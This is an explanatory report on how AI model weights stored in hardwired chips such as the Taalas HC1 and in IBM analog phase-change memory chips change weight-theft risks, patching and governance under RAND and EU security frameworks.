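# Security and governance of AI models whose weights are held in analog, neuromorphic or hardwired chips

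## How model weights are stored, and why rules assume a file

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to any input. A large language model has billions of them. Almost every model in use today has its weights stored in a digital file, which the operator loads onto general-purpose chips to run the model. A much smaller group of chips holds weights in other ways. Some have the weights built into their wiring, and others store them as the electrical state of analog memory cells. In a few experimental devices, the weights form inside the hardware itself, so no file ever needs to exist.

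How weights are stored matters outside engineering because the people who wrote today's safeguards had files in mind. Companies protect a model by controlling who can copy its file. Auditors expect to inspect the file. Officials who want to keep certain people from getting a model consider where its file may go and how powerful the accompanying chips may be, which is what US export thresholds measure. These practices need review when the weights are part of a physical device.

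### From the file to the processor

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model's outputs are good. The weights then normally stay fixed. Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and most of the computation is multiplication. Each layer of the network multiplies its input numbers by its own table of weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer.

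On an ordinary accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), the server copies the weights from a drive into its main memory and then into the fast memory beside the processor. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the processor fetches the weights block by block into its arithmetic units, uses each block, and overwrites it with the next. The fetching often takes more time and energy than the arithmetic. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck, and aihwkit's *Analog AI*, a guide to IBM's open software for simulating analog chips, presents its removal as the main reason for doing arithmetic where the weights are stored.

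A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. The largest models take up terabytes, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

Anyone with access to the file can copy it perfectly, whatever its size. A digital memory cell holds one of two distinct states. If a stored 1 has faded a little, the reading circuit still registers a 1 and writes a new one at full strength, so small physical errors don't accumulate from copy to copy. A hash, which is a short value computed from the file, confirms that the copy matches bit for bit. The copy runs on any hardware with enough memory and suitable software. The owner still has the original, so no missing file reveals the theft.

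Someone who steals a weight file also avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an inference cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. No one can retrieve every copy of a leaked file, and by 2024 at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked.

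### Four arrangements

Weights are usually *loaded from a file*, as just described. The chip is generic, and the memory beside it loses its contents when the power goes off, so an unplugged GPU contains no model.

In a *hardwired* model, the manufacturer fixes the weights in the chip's circuits, as the start-up Taalas does with a language model. The file still exists as the master copy, because the factory needs it to lay out the chip, but the chip never loads it. Nobody can update the weights after the chip is made.

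Weights *programmed into analog memory* also begin as a master copy. Engineers usually train the model on GPUs, then set each memory cell on the chip to a physical value that represents a weight. The owner can reprogram the cells, and some types, such as flash and phase-change memory, keep their values without power.

Weights *learned in the device* are trained in the hardware itself. In the version that aihwkit describes, the chip runs an example forward through its memory arrays, sends the error backward through the same arrays, and applies electrical pulses that adjust each cell in proportion to the correction it needs. The resulting weights may never have existed as a digital file. If they also depend on the quirks of one chip, they would be of little use in another. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this mortal computation.

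### Multiplying with a grid of four cells

Analog chips of this kind use a crossbar, a grid of memory cells in which horizontal wires (rows) carry inputs and vertical wires (columns) collect outputs. The cell at each crossing stores a weight as its conductance, or how readily it lets current through.

Take the smallest useful case, two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens (µS):

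| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 µS | 30 µS |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 40 µS | 20 µS |

By Ohm's law the current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so every cell performs one multiplication. The currents that flow into the same column simply add together, by Kirchhoff's current law. This gives

- column 1: 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 2 + 4 = 6 microamperes
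- column 2: 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 6 + 2 = 8 microamperes

If 0.1 volts stands for an input of 1 and 10 µS for a weight of 1, the inputs are 2 and 1, and the weights are 1 and 3 in the top row and 4 and 2 in the bottom row. The outputs are 6 (2×1 + 1×4) and 8 (2×3 + 1×2). The grid does these four multiplications and two additions in one step, without moving any weights. A grid of 256 rows and 256 columns would do 65,536 multiplications in one step.

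Conductance cannot be negative, but many weights are, so designers usually use at least two cells for each weight, one for the positive part and one for the negative, and subtract the second from the first. If 10 µS represents one unit of weight, a weight of −2 might be stored as a positive cell at 10 µS and a negative cell at 30 µS.

If the 40 µS cell in the example drifts to 38, column 1 delivers 5.8 microamperes instead of 6, and no circuit on the chip can detect the error, because 38 is as valid a value as 40. Cells also differ slightly from one another when new. Engineers partly compensate by exposing the model to similar imperfections during training, so that it tolerates them. But a second chip programmed from measurements of the first would have the first chip's errors as well as its own. It is much better to program each chip from the master copy, so the weights on a programmed analog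 chip normally also exist in an ordinary file.

### Analog, in-memory and neuromorphic

*Analog*, *in-memory* and *neuromorphic* describe different properties of a chip, though writers often use them interchangeably. An analog chip represents numbers as a continuously variable quantity, such as conductance. An in-memory chip does arithmetic inside the array that stores the weights. A neuromorphic chip is modelled on nervous systems, often with units that communicate in brief pulses called spikes. The crossbar above is analog and in-memory, but it doesn't use spikes.

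IBM's NorthPole chip is fully digital, although IBM describes it as brain-inspired and it places memory right beside its arithmetic circuits. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) describes a test in which IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. At four bits per weight, the model took up about 1.5 gigabytes, so it fitted entirely within the cards' on-chip memory of roughly 3 gigabytes (192 megabytes per card). That memory is SRAM, ordinary digital memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The weights therefore have to be loaded from a file, which puts NorthPole in the same category as GPUs for security purposes.

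Many spiking chips are also digital, including Intel's Loihi and IBM's earlier TrueNorth. So is SpiNNaker, a large machine from the University of Manchester that simulates neurons on conventional processor cores, although Kashif and colleagues list it among mixed-signal systems, which combine analog and digital circuits. That error is minor, but their larger argument is imprecise in a similar way. They contend that regulators assume weights are static and open to inspection, and that neuromorphic hardware breaks this assumption. This is true of chips that keep learning in use, but not of a spiking chip that runs fixed weights from a file, which an auditor can request.

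### RAND's five security levels

Most current thinking about the theft of weights goes back to RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed some thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each. The levels are cumulative, and each has a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that a system would probably need to reach it.

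| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Best-effort encryption, access controls, an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage on servers only, monitoring of copies across the company's network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Central storage, software interfaces that make copying harder |
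| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, advanced defences against side channels, formal verification of key hardware |

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data even while a program is using it, typically by keeping memory encrypted. A side channel is information that a machine unintentionally gives off as it runs, for example through its power use. RAND wrote that achieving SL5, the top level, "is currently not possible."

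The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four cover familiar computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them, for example by finding a forgotten, less well guarded copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI; indirect access to data or networks, such as through wiretaps and side channels; physical intrusion; compromise of suppliers; and bribing, extorting or planting people. The attacks specific to AI include model extraction, which recovers a model's details from its behaviour, and distillation, which trains a second model on the outputs of the first.

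The experts largely agreed on how feasible the familiar intrusions are. Their answers varied widely for attacks through physical access, suppliers and human sources, and especially for side channels. They agreed mainly that nobody knew how feasible extraction and distillation are. This uncertainty matters for chips that hold their own weights, because moving a model into hardware can take it off the network but still leaves it exposed to theft through physical access, the supply chain and the chip's own emissions, the routes on which the experts disagreed most.

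Some defences also depend on the file being large. RAND counts size as an advantage for the defender, since terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. If output is limited to one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file needs more than eleven days to leave the building. The experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical. The limits would slow the theft of a file, but not of a chip that contains the weights, because a person can carry the chip out of the building.

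For SL5, RAND recommended developing something like a hardware security module for AI, a sealed device that uses a secret without revealing it. A hardwired chip is a little like one, since it takes inputs and returns only outputs. But a security module must also withstand being opened and reject commands from unauthorised users, and putting the weights in metal doesn't by itself provide either protection.

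### How developers and governments have used the framework

Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its safety framework in February 2025, reasoning that someone with access to a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties the levels to what a model can do. For models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, it recommends "2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of the company's AI capabilities teams.

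Google adopts RAND's goals but not its benchmarks, which happens to suit unusual hardware. Withstanding a criminal syndicate is a sensible goal for a hardwired chip, but a benchmark such as encrypting the weights in storage is hard to apply because the chip's circuits must compute with the unencrypted values.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" will likely be needed for models that could either substitute for scarce experts in creating novel chemical or biological weapons, or automate or dramatically accelerate top-tier research. This is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone, arguing that one company's restraint does little if its competitors carry on.

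The European Union's guidance also assumes that weights are stored as a file, and it is much more detailed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names the RAND report as an example of relevant guidance. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to keeping a register of every device and location where unreleased weights are stored, and to setting up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. They also commit to encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and to decrypting them only into non-persistent memory.

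A programmed analog chip can hardly meet that last measure, because it works by holding usable weights in persistent memory. The register carries over easily as an inventory of chips. The European Commission's text also lets signatories depart from a listed measure if they reach the same objective by other means, so a company with hardwired or analog chips could make a case for different measures, though it would still have to work out what that case is.

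### Three questions for every chip

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, describes weights as "discrete digital artifacts" that a company can isolate, and observes that a stolen weight file gives the thief a working capability at once. Both statements are true of a file, but either one can be false of weights in a chip while the other is true. Three questions help establish which of them still apply to a given chip.

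Security and auditing both depend on whether a digital copy of the weights exists anywhere. If a master copy sits on a server at the developer, the chip designer or the factory, all of RAND's advice still applies to that server, however well the chip itself protects the weights. An auditor can also examine that copy. If there has never been one, a thief has no such file to steal, but an auditor can't inspect the weights in the usual way.

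Whether anyone can read the weights out of a chip depends on the kind of memory, any test circuits the maker left in place, the equipment and patience of whoever holds the chip, and how exact the result must be. An imprecise reading of an analog array might still yield a model that works fairly well, and someone who wants a capable model does not need a perfect one.

A thief may be able to use a stolen hardwired chip without extracting the weights, because the chip contains both the model and the circuits that run it. Unless its maker has added a lock, the chip may need little more than power, a suitable connector and some software. A GPU is a general-purpose processor, so someone who steals one still has to find a model elsewhere. However, a stolen hardwired chip gives the thief only one copy of the model to run, whereas a stolen file can be copied to ten thousand machines.

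## A language model fixed in silicon, the Taalas HC1

The clearest commercial example of a hardwired model is the HC1, a chip that the Toronto start-up Taalas unveiled in February 2026. It can run only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights and which Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that a team of 24 developed this first product at a cost of $30 million. The HC1 is fully digital, so its weights don't drift or vary from cell to cell as weights in analog arrays do.

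### How the weights get into the metal

A factory builds a chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. It prints each layer using one or more photomasks, plates that carry the layer's pattern. In mask ROM, a type of read-only memory, the pattern permanently sets the memory's contents. Taalas stores the model's weights in mask ROM. A new model requires changes to two metal layers, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), which draws on an interview with the company. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the chip has more than 100 layers, so an HC1 made for another model would have the same transistors and nearly all the same wiring.

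Taalas says that a single transistor can store four bits of weight and also do the multiplication, but it keeps the method secret. An unbuilt design from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), shows one way that wiring can do such work. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the design gives each output 16 regions, one per value, and a metal wire leads each input to the region that matches its weight. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total once by that region's value.

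Suppose the inputs are 2, 5, 1 and 3, and their weights are 3, 3, 1 and 1. The usual method takes four multiplications: 2×3 + 5×3 + 1×1 + 3×1 = 25. Grouping the inputs by weight takes only two, because (2 + 5)×3 + (1 + 3)×1 = 25. In the model that Liu and colleagues chose, an output can have 2,880 inputs, and grouping reduces the 2,880 multiplications to 16. Each weight exists only as the route of a wire, not as data in a memory cell.

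Part of the HC1 is rewritable SRAM, which stores the model's intermediate results for the conversation so far. It can also hold low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. A layer normally computes Wx, where W is the table of weights and x is the list of inputs. With an adapter, it computes Wx + B(Ax), where A and B are two thin tables of extra weights. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter with 16 rows in A and 16 columns in B has 131,072, less than 1% as many. An operator can load one adapter for legal documents and another for customer service, using the same 8 billion fixed weights for both.

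The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the HC1 on its 6-nanometre process. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that current machines can print in one piece, and has 53 billion transistors. It sits on a card that draws about 200 watts and fits a standard PCI-Express slot, the kind used for graphics cards in office computers.

### Speed and accuracy

Taalas claims, based on its own measurement, that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports getting almost 16,000 from the company's public chatbot. For the same model, it lists about 230 tokens per second for Nvidia's H200 GPU and 1,936 for Cerebras, the fastest of the specialised rivals. These speeds are per user. A GPU normally serves many users at once, so its total output is much higher than 230 tokens per second, and the HC1's lead in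 total output per machine is smaller than its lead per user.

Taalas made the chip denser by storing the model's weights in fewer bits, which makes the model less accurate. Developers normally release weights at 16 bits each. Taalas reduced them to a mix of 3 bits, which can express only 8 values, and 6 bits, which can express 64. Bajic concedes that this lowers quality compared with the same model on a GPU. The newsletter author kaitchup, who worked on evaluation and quantization (reducing weights to fewer bits) as a Taalas contractor, writes in *Taalas HC1* that it "clearly impacts model quality". The model was also old by launch and small enough to run slowly on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card.

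Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen into working cards in two months. The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, presumed a long lead time after reading that standard 4-bit weights would have to wait for the next generation. The two are compatible because two months is the time to put another model on an existing design, whereas changing the number format requires a new design. Taalas had existed for two and a half years when it showed its first design.

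### From three gigabytes to fifty chips

Eight billion weights take up 3 gigabytes at 3 bits each and 6 gigabytes at 6 bits each. The HC1 uses a mix of the two, so its weights must take up between 3 and 6 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights as Meta released them. Anyone who recovered the weights from the chip would get the reduced version, because the chip doesn't contain the discarded bits.

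A model this small gets little protection from its file size. Even under RAND's limit of one megabyte per second, an attacker could transfer a 3-gigabyte file out in 50 minutes.

Larger models need more chips. Taalas's second design, the HC2, should hold about 20 billion weights per chip in 4-bit formats, or 10 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights would then need 50 chips, compared with 125 HC1s. DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion weights, would need 34. A Taalas executive told The Next Platform that even "trillions" of weights would need only a few tens of chips. That is consistent with the figure for one trillion weights, but three trillion would need 150 chips.

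Each of those 50 chips would contain a different part of the model, pass its results to the next, and need its own version of the two custom layers, so one model would require at least 100 masks. A stolen HC1 contains a complete language model, but a thief would need all 50 cards to get any sensible output from the larger model.

### The sale to AMD

In February 2026 Taalas planned to have a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 in its laboratory by spring, and a frontier model on the HC2 in service by winter. On 6 August the American chipmaker AMD announced that it had agreed to buy the company (AMD, 2026). It completed the purchase on 17 November, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean outlet iNews24. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, including up to $1.4 billion that AMD will pay only if certain conditions are met.

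The purchase moves hardwired models from a team of two dozen to one of the largest suppliers of AI chips. AMD intends to add the technology to its accelerator plans and build systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs. The security of these systems will depend on the GPUs as much as on the hardwired chips. If a GPU in the same rack runs the same model, for instance to serve customers who need full accuracy, its server must hold a weight file, which an intruder can copy as before.

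### What it costs to hardwire a model

Whether developers will hardwire their best models depends largely on the price of masks. Liu and colleagues calculated this cost for GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. Building a separate small multiplier for every weight would take 176,000 square millimetres of circuitry, spread over more than 200 different chips. Each chip would need its own set of masks, which costs around $30 million at 5 nanometres, so the masks alone would cost over $6 billion.

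Their alternative puts the weights entirely in four upper metal layers. This shrinks the design to 16 chips. Because the transistors and lower wiring are identical on all 16, the chips can share 60 of their 70 masks, including all the most expensive ones. Sharing cuts the cost of masks from $480 million for 16 separate sets to $65 million. Liu and colleagues estimate the total up-front cost at $184 million, and the cost of changing the weights in the same design at $44.3 million. They completed a layout and simulated it, but didn't manufacture the chip. The token embeddings, the tables that turn each word into a list of numbers, stay in ordinary memory beside the chip, so even this design loads some of its weights from a file.

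Taalas says that training a model costs about 100 times as much as getting a customised chip in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, a $44.3 million update would correspond to a model that cost about $4.4 billion to train. But mask prices depend on the manufacturing process and the number of different chips, not on what the developer spent on training, so a single ratio is unlikely to hold for both an 8-billion-weight model and one that fills 50 chips.

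*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes low-cost hardwired cartridges for laptops, made on an older 28-nanometre process. A model with 1.1 billion weights would fit on one chip and cost $52 per unit in volumes above 100,000, and a 7-billion-weight model would take eight smaller chips in one package and cost $165. These prices come from an analytical model of the design, and Li warns that the wiring could take up about twice the area assumed. The laptop's processor would still keep track of the conversation and calculate which earlier words bear on the next one. If these prices prove realistic, hardwired models could end up in consumer goods, where the maker has no control over them after the sale.

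### Where the copies are

A hardwired chip starts as a file that passes through several companies before its contents are fixed in metal. The table shows the file's path for a hypothetical secret model built into a chip the way Taalas makes the HC1.

| Place | What is there | What a thief could get |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The original weight file | The full model, at full accuracy |
| Chip designer | The file from the developer, the version with fewer bits, the chip layout | A model that runs on any GPU |
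| Mask maker | Layout data for the custom layers, the masks | The weights as a pattern, which the thief would still have to decode |
| Foundry | Masks, part-finished wafers, finished and rejected chips | The same pattern, or working chips that nobody ordered |
| Data centre or customer | Finished cards, adapter files | A working card, but no weight file |

Hardwiring improves security most in the last row. An intruder who takes complete control of a GPU server can copy the weights from storage or memory. A server with HC1 cards needs no weight file to run them, and the cards accept text and return text. The intruder can still use the model for as long as the break-in lasts, record its answers and steal any adapters, which are ordinary files. At this point in the chain, many of the familiar intrusions on RAND's list of 38 would not yield the weights.

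Hardwiring a model doesn't remove any of the earlier opportunities to steal its weights. The developer still has the original weights, and now has to send them to a chip designer, who turns them into a layout and sends it to a mask maker and a foundry. A foundry may make its own masks, which removes one transfer. A developer that runs its models on its own GPUs doesn't need to give the weights to any of these companies. Under the European Commission's code, a company that hardwired an unreleased model would have to list all of these places in its register of where the weights are stored. Bajic's announcement describes how fast this chain works but not how Taalas secures it.

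Only two of the HC1's layers differ between models, so only the masks for those layers contain anything secret, and a foundry could guard them more strictly than the rest. In the design by Liu and colleagues, ten masks vary per chip, or 160 for the 16 chips. A factory that already tracks every mask it owns can manage to guard 160 of them. The layout data is harder to protect because it is a file, which an insider can copy without anything going missing.

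A thief can also steal a finished card, plug it in and use the model. Extracting the weights is harder. No software can read out the fixed memory, but specialists with laboratory equipment can examine a chip's structure and recover what it stores. Li estimates that copying weights out of a conventional device costs about $2,000, while extracting them from a hardwired chip requires specialised equipment costing more than $50,000. Li accepts that side channels remain a weakness.

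Li's figure is an estimate for an older process with larger features, and nobody tested it on a chip. The cost would probably be higher for an HC1. A cost of $50,000 may well stop a hobbyist from copying a $165 cartridge, but it would hardly delay a government or a large competitor that wanted a model whose training had cost tens of millions. If the same model were also on open sale in a hundred thousand cartridges, they could buy one instead of stealing it.

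The HC1 has not tested any of this, because Llama's weights were public before Taalas began. Anyone can download them at higher accuracy than the chip offers. Bajic says Taalas chose the model partly because its open availability kept the "logistical effort" small. With a secret model, Taalas would have to transfer the weights securely, vet staff and guard the masks, and its work with Llama provides little evidence of how difficult or expensive that would be.

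### No patch and no recall

Developers often discover problems after they release a model. Users find a phrasing that gets around its refusals, or researchers show that it can provide more information about making a pathogen than its tests suggested. If the model runs from a file on the developer's own servers, the developer can retrain it and replace the file everywhere within hours of having a better version. The weights in a hardwired chip are fixed when the foundry makes it. Correcting them requires new masks, new chips (two months at Taalas's stated pace) and a visit to every machine that contains an old chip.

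How much this matters depends on who controls the HC1 cards. Taalas launched the HC1 as a service, keeping the chips itself and giving customers access over the internet. This lets Taalas filter the model's inputs and outputs, load an adapter that corrects the fault, or switch the cards off. Once a customer owns the card, each of these steps needs the customer's cooperation, so Taalas can't rely on an adapter as a substitute for a patch.

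The Next Platform suggests that buyers might order between a few hundred thousand and a few million chips for one model, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could be among the customers. A developer could keep all of those chips in its own data centres and recall them by removing cards from racks. *AI baked into silicon*, in the newsletter falkai, instead discusses wearable devices such as smart glasses. Buyers could not change the model in these devices, and the developer could not get all of them back.

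A leaked or openly released weight file can't be recalled either, and it is worse in one respect because whoever has it can remove the model's safeguards. The owner of a hardwired chip can't alter the weights, but an adapter can still change the model's behaviour, for the worse as easily as for the better. Training an adapter normally requires access to the weights, which are openly available for Llama but would be hard to obtain for a secret model. A maker could also design the chip to accept only adapters that carry the maker's digital signature.

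A counterargument is that hardwired models go out of date too fast to do much lasting harm. The HC1's model was 19 months old at launch. Liu and colleagues assume that operators will replace the weights every year, and falkai expects device makers to welcome yearly replacement because it gives customers a reason to buy again. On this view, a flawed chip will be about to be discarded by the time anyone has organised a recall, and a stolen one will soon lose its value.

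The second half of that argument is stronger. A competitor who steals last year's model gains little if better ones are free to download. But obsolete chips still work, and owners may have good reasons to keep them. The Next Platform argues that the gaps between major releases are lengthening and that users grow attached to particular models, as OpenAI found when many customers complained about being moved to GPT-5. A cheap card that responds instantly and costs little to run could stay in service for years, or go to a second owner the maker doesn't know about.

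A dangerous ability remains dangerous even when newer models have more of it. If a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, that help will be just as good five years later unless defences have improved. Llama 3.1 8B is far too weak for this to be a pressing concern, but it would be one for the models for which Google and Anthropic recommend stronger security. A developer who sold such a model on hardwired cards would have to be confident when the masks were made that its tests had missed nothing serious.

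## Analog memory chips programmed from a digital copy

Analog memory chips leave the factory blank. The owner writes a model into their memory cells and can replace it later, whereas the owner of a Taalas card can't change the 8 billion weights fixed in its wiring. IBM researchers have published detailed accounts of how to write a model into phase-change memory (PCM).

A phase-change memory (PCM) cell contains a speck of germanium-antimony-tellurium alloy on top of a tiny heater. A short, strong electrical pulse melts part of the alloy, which then cools so fast that its atoms stay disordered and conduct poorly. A weaker pulse lets the atoms settle into crystals, which conduct well. By varying the pulses, engineers can set a cell's conductance between these two extremes.

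### Training, writing and correcting

Engineers first train the model normally on GPUs, then train it further while software simulates the chip's errors. At each step the software adds random errors to the weights, computes the output with them, and uses the mistakes in the output to adjust the clean weights. This moves the model towards weights that still work when slightly wrong. In *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier this way for 200 extra passes through its training pictures, with simulated writing errors twice as large as those measured on real cells.

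Next, software converts each weight into a target conductance. The largest weight in an array gets the highest conductance that the cells can reliably reach, and the others are scaled in proportion:

target conductance = weight × (highest conductance ÷ largest weight)

Le Gallo and colleagues measured conductance in counts of the chip's readout circuit, with a maximum of 160. If the largest weight in an array is 0.5 and is stored as 160 counts, a weight of 0.2 becomes 64 counts, and an error of 5 counts changes it by 8%. If the array also contained a weight of 2.0, the weight of 0.2 would become only 16 counts, and the same error would change it by 31%. Training for analog chips therefore usually also limits the size of the largest weights.

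The chip then writes the weights. Each weight is stored in four cells, two for positive values and two for negative. The chip resets all four to nearly zero, sends a pulse to the cell being tuned, reads the result, and adjusts the next pulse according to how far off it is. It stops when the value is within 5 counts of the target or after 30 attempts. This loop removes most of the variation between cells. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) calls the remaining error programming noise and reports that it is the main source of error in the 64-core chip.

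The readout circuits also differ slightly from one another, so engineers calibrate them once, and the same settings work for any model the chip holds. Le Gallo and colleagues found that, after programming and calibration, the chip multiplied about as precisely as a digital chip with weights of between 3 and 4 bits.

The values don't stay where the chip put them. In PCM, conductance declines with time according to

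G(t) = G(t₀) × (t / t₀)^(−ν)

where t₀ is the time of the first measurement and ν, the drift exponent, differs a little from cell to cell. Suppose two cells have the same conductance one minute after writing, and their exponents are 0.05 and 0.06. A week (about 10,000 minutes) later, the first is down to 63% of its original value and the second to 58%. The chip can multiply all its results by about 1.66 to restore the average, but the first cell will then count for about 5% too much and the second for about 5% too little. A common correction therefore removes most of the drift but not all of it.

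Drift also slows over time. With an exponent of 0.05, a cell loses 11% between its first day and its tenth, and another 11% of what remains between the tenth and the hundredth. Engineers can allow for some of the drift in advance. *Closing the accuracy gap between analog and digital AI* describes an algorithm that chooses target values to account for expected writing errors and later drift.

### The chips IBM has made

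Le Gallo and colleagues described a 64-core chip in *Nature Electronics* in 2023. It measures 12 by 12 millimetres, and each core holds a grid of 256 by 256 weights. The total of 4,194,304 weights is stored in almost 17 million phase-change memory cells. On CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small pictures into ten categories, the chip classified 92.81% correctly, compared with 93.67% for the same model in software. The largest network they ran on it, which captioned photographs, had 4.08 million weights and used all 64 cores. Its captions scored about as well as those from the software version.

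The chip reaches its peak throughput of 63.1 TOPS only in a fast, less precise mode. All the accuracy tests used a mode that measures positive and negative contributions separately and reaches 16.1 TOPS. A separate circuit board also had to carry the results from one layer to the next.

A second IBM design, published the same year in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023), spread a speech model with 45 million weights over five chips. IBM used the published weights without noise-tolerant training and kept one small, sensitive layer digital. The chips got 9.26% of words wrong at best, compared with 7.45% in software. In an earlier run that lacked the last refinement, the error rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points after more than a week with no recalibration or rewriting.

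The first sizeable transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, followed in 2025. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, Mackin, Rasch and colleagues (2025) put 7.1 million weights into 28.3 million cells on a single chip. ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12 of its layers, and would have needed about 85 million if each layer had its own. Its average score on seven language tasks was 1.8% below the software version, and noise-tolerant training accounted for 4.4% of its accuracy. Drift lowered the score by about 5% over 30 days, and recalibration cut that loss to less than 1%.

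ALBERT classifies and compares sentences and doesn't write them. It is also more than a thousand times smaller than the model in Taalas's HC1.

### Language models in simulation

For larger language models, researchers simulate the chip's errors on GPUs. Büchel and colleagues added the programming noise known from the 64-core chip to Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with more than 3 billion weights. The model's average score on nine tests fell from 70.0 to 62.0, and its score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 79.9 to 58.5.

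The model was then retrained by distillation. The original model generated 20 billion tokens of text, and a copy with noisy weights was trained to reproduce the original's predictions. This took about 230 hours on 96 older GPUs. The retrained model averaged 66.2 with noise, which recovered about half of the drop in score, and scored 71.4 on the mathematics problems. Limiting the largest weights helped more than adding noise during training, and doing both worked best.

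Noise also affected the model's safety behaviour. Phi-3-mini normally refused 82% of the harmful requests in one test. With simulated noise it refused 73% on average, and the rate varied by about 7 points between random draws. The retrained version refused 81%. A small Llama model showed no such decline. Each random draw represents another chip programmed from the same file, so a developer who tests only the file could miss a chip that refuses less. It would be prudent to test a sample of programmed chips too.

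Retraining may soon be unnecessary. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulated the 14-billion-weight model Phi-4 on resistive memory, another kind of analog cell. In the simulation, the model's accuracy one day after programming was 27.0%, compared with 74.4% in ordinary software. The paper's method raised the simulated chip's accuracy to 72.2% without training any weights.

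The method rewrites the calculation in an equivalent form that suffers less from analog errors. Part of each layer's input is the same every time, so a digital circuit handles that part and the array handles only the rest. The method also mixes weights so that no single one dominates. For example, it can replace the pair 8 and 0 with (8 + 0)/√2 and (8 − 0)/√2, which are both about 5.7. The largest value is smaller, so the array can use more of its range for every weight. Digital circuits apply matching operations to the inputs and outputs, so the layer still computes the same function. With a method like this, someone who downloads an open model could prepare it for an analog chip without a training cluster.

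*ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words matter, to guide noise-tolerant training. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) leaves the main weights fixed in the analog arrays and trains only a small adapter, which learns the new task and compensates for hardware errors. Its experiments used Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

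How well a language model tolerates faulty weights also depends on how it generates text. Most models write one token at a time and can't revise it, so an early error affects everything that follows. Diffusion language models fill in a passage over several rounds. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) finds that they tolerate faulty weights better because they commit to each word later, when more of the context is settled.

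### How many chips a large model would need

Analog chips of this kind have to hold the whole model at once. Ambrogio and colleagues explain that rewriting phase-change memory during use is too slow and uses too much power, and that the cells eventually wear out. The number of weights each chip can hold therefore determines how many chips a model needs.

| Chip | Weights per chip | Chips for 8 billion weights | Chips for 1 trillion weights |
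|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's 64-core chip | 4,194,304 | 1,908 | 238,419 |
| IBM's speech chip, densest setting | 17,825,792 | 449 | 56,099 |
| Taalas HC1 (hardwired) | 8 billion | 1 | 125 |

These are minimum figures. The speech model would have fitted on three chips if it could have used every cell at the densest setting, but IBM used five because some layers needed extra cells for accuracy and parts of the chips stayed empty. The 1,908 chips would have a combined area of about 0.27 square metres, over 300 times that of one HC1. Part of the difference comes from IBM's older manufacturing process, which is 14 nanometres compared with the HC1's 6.

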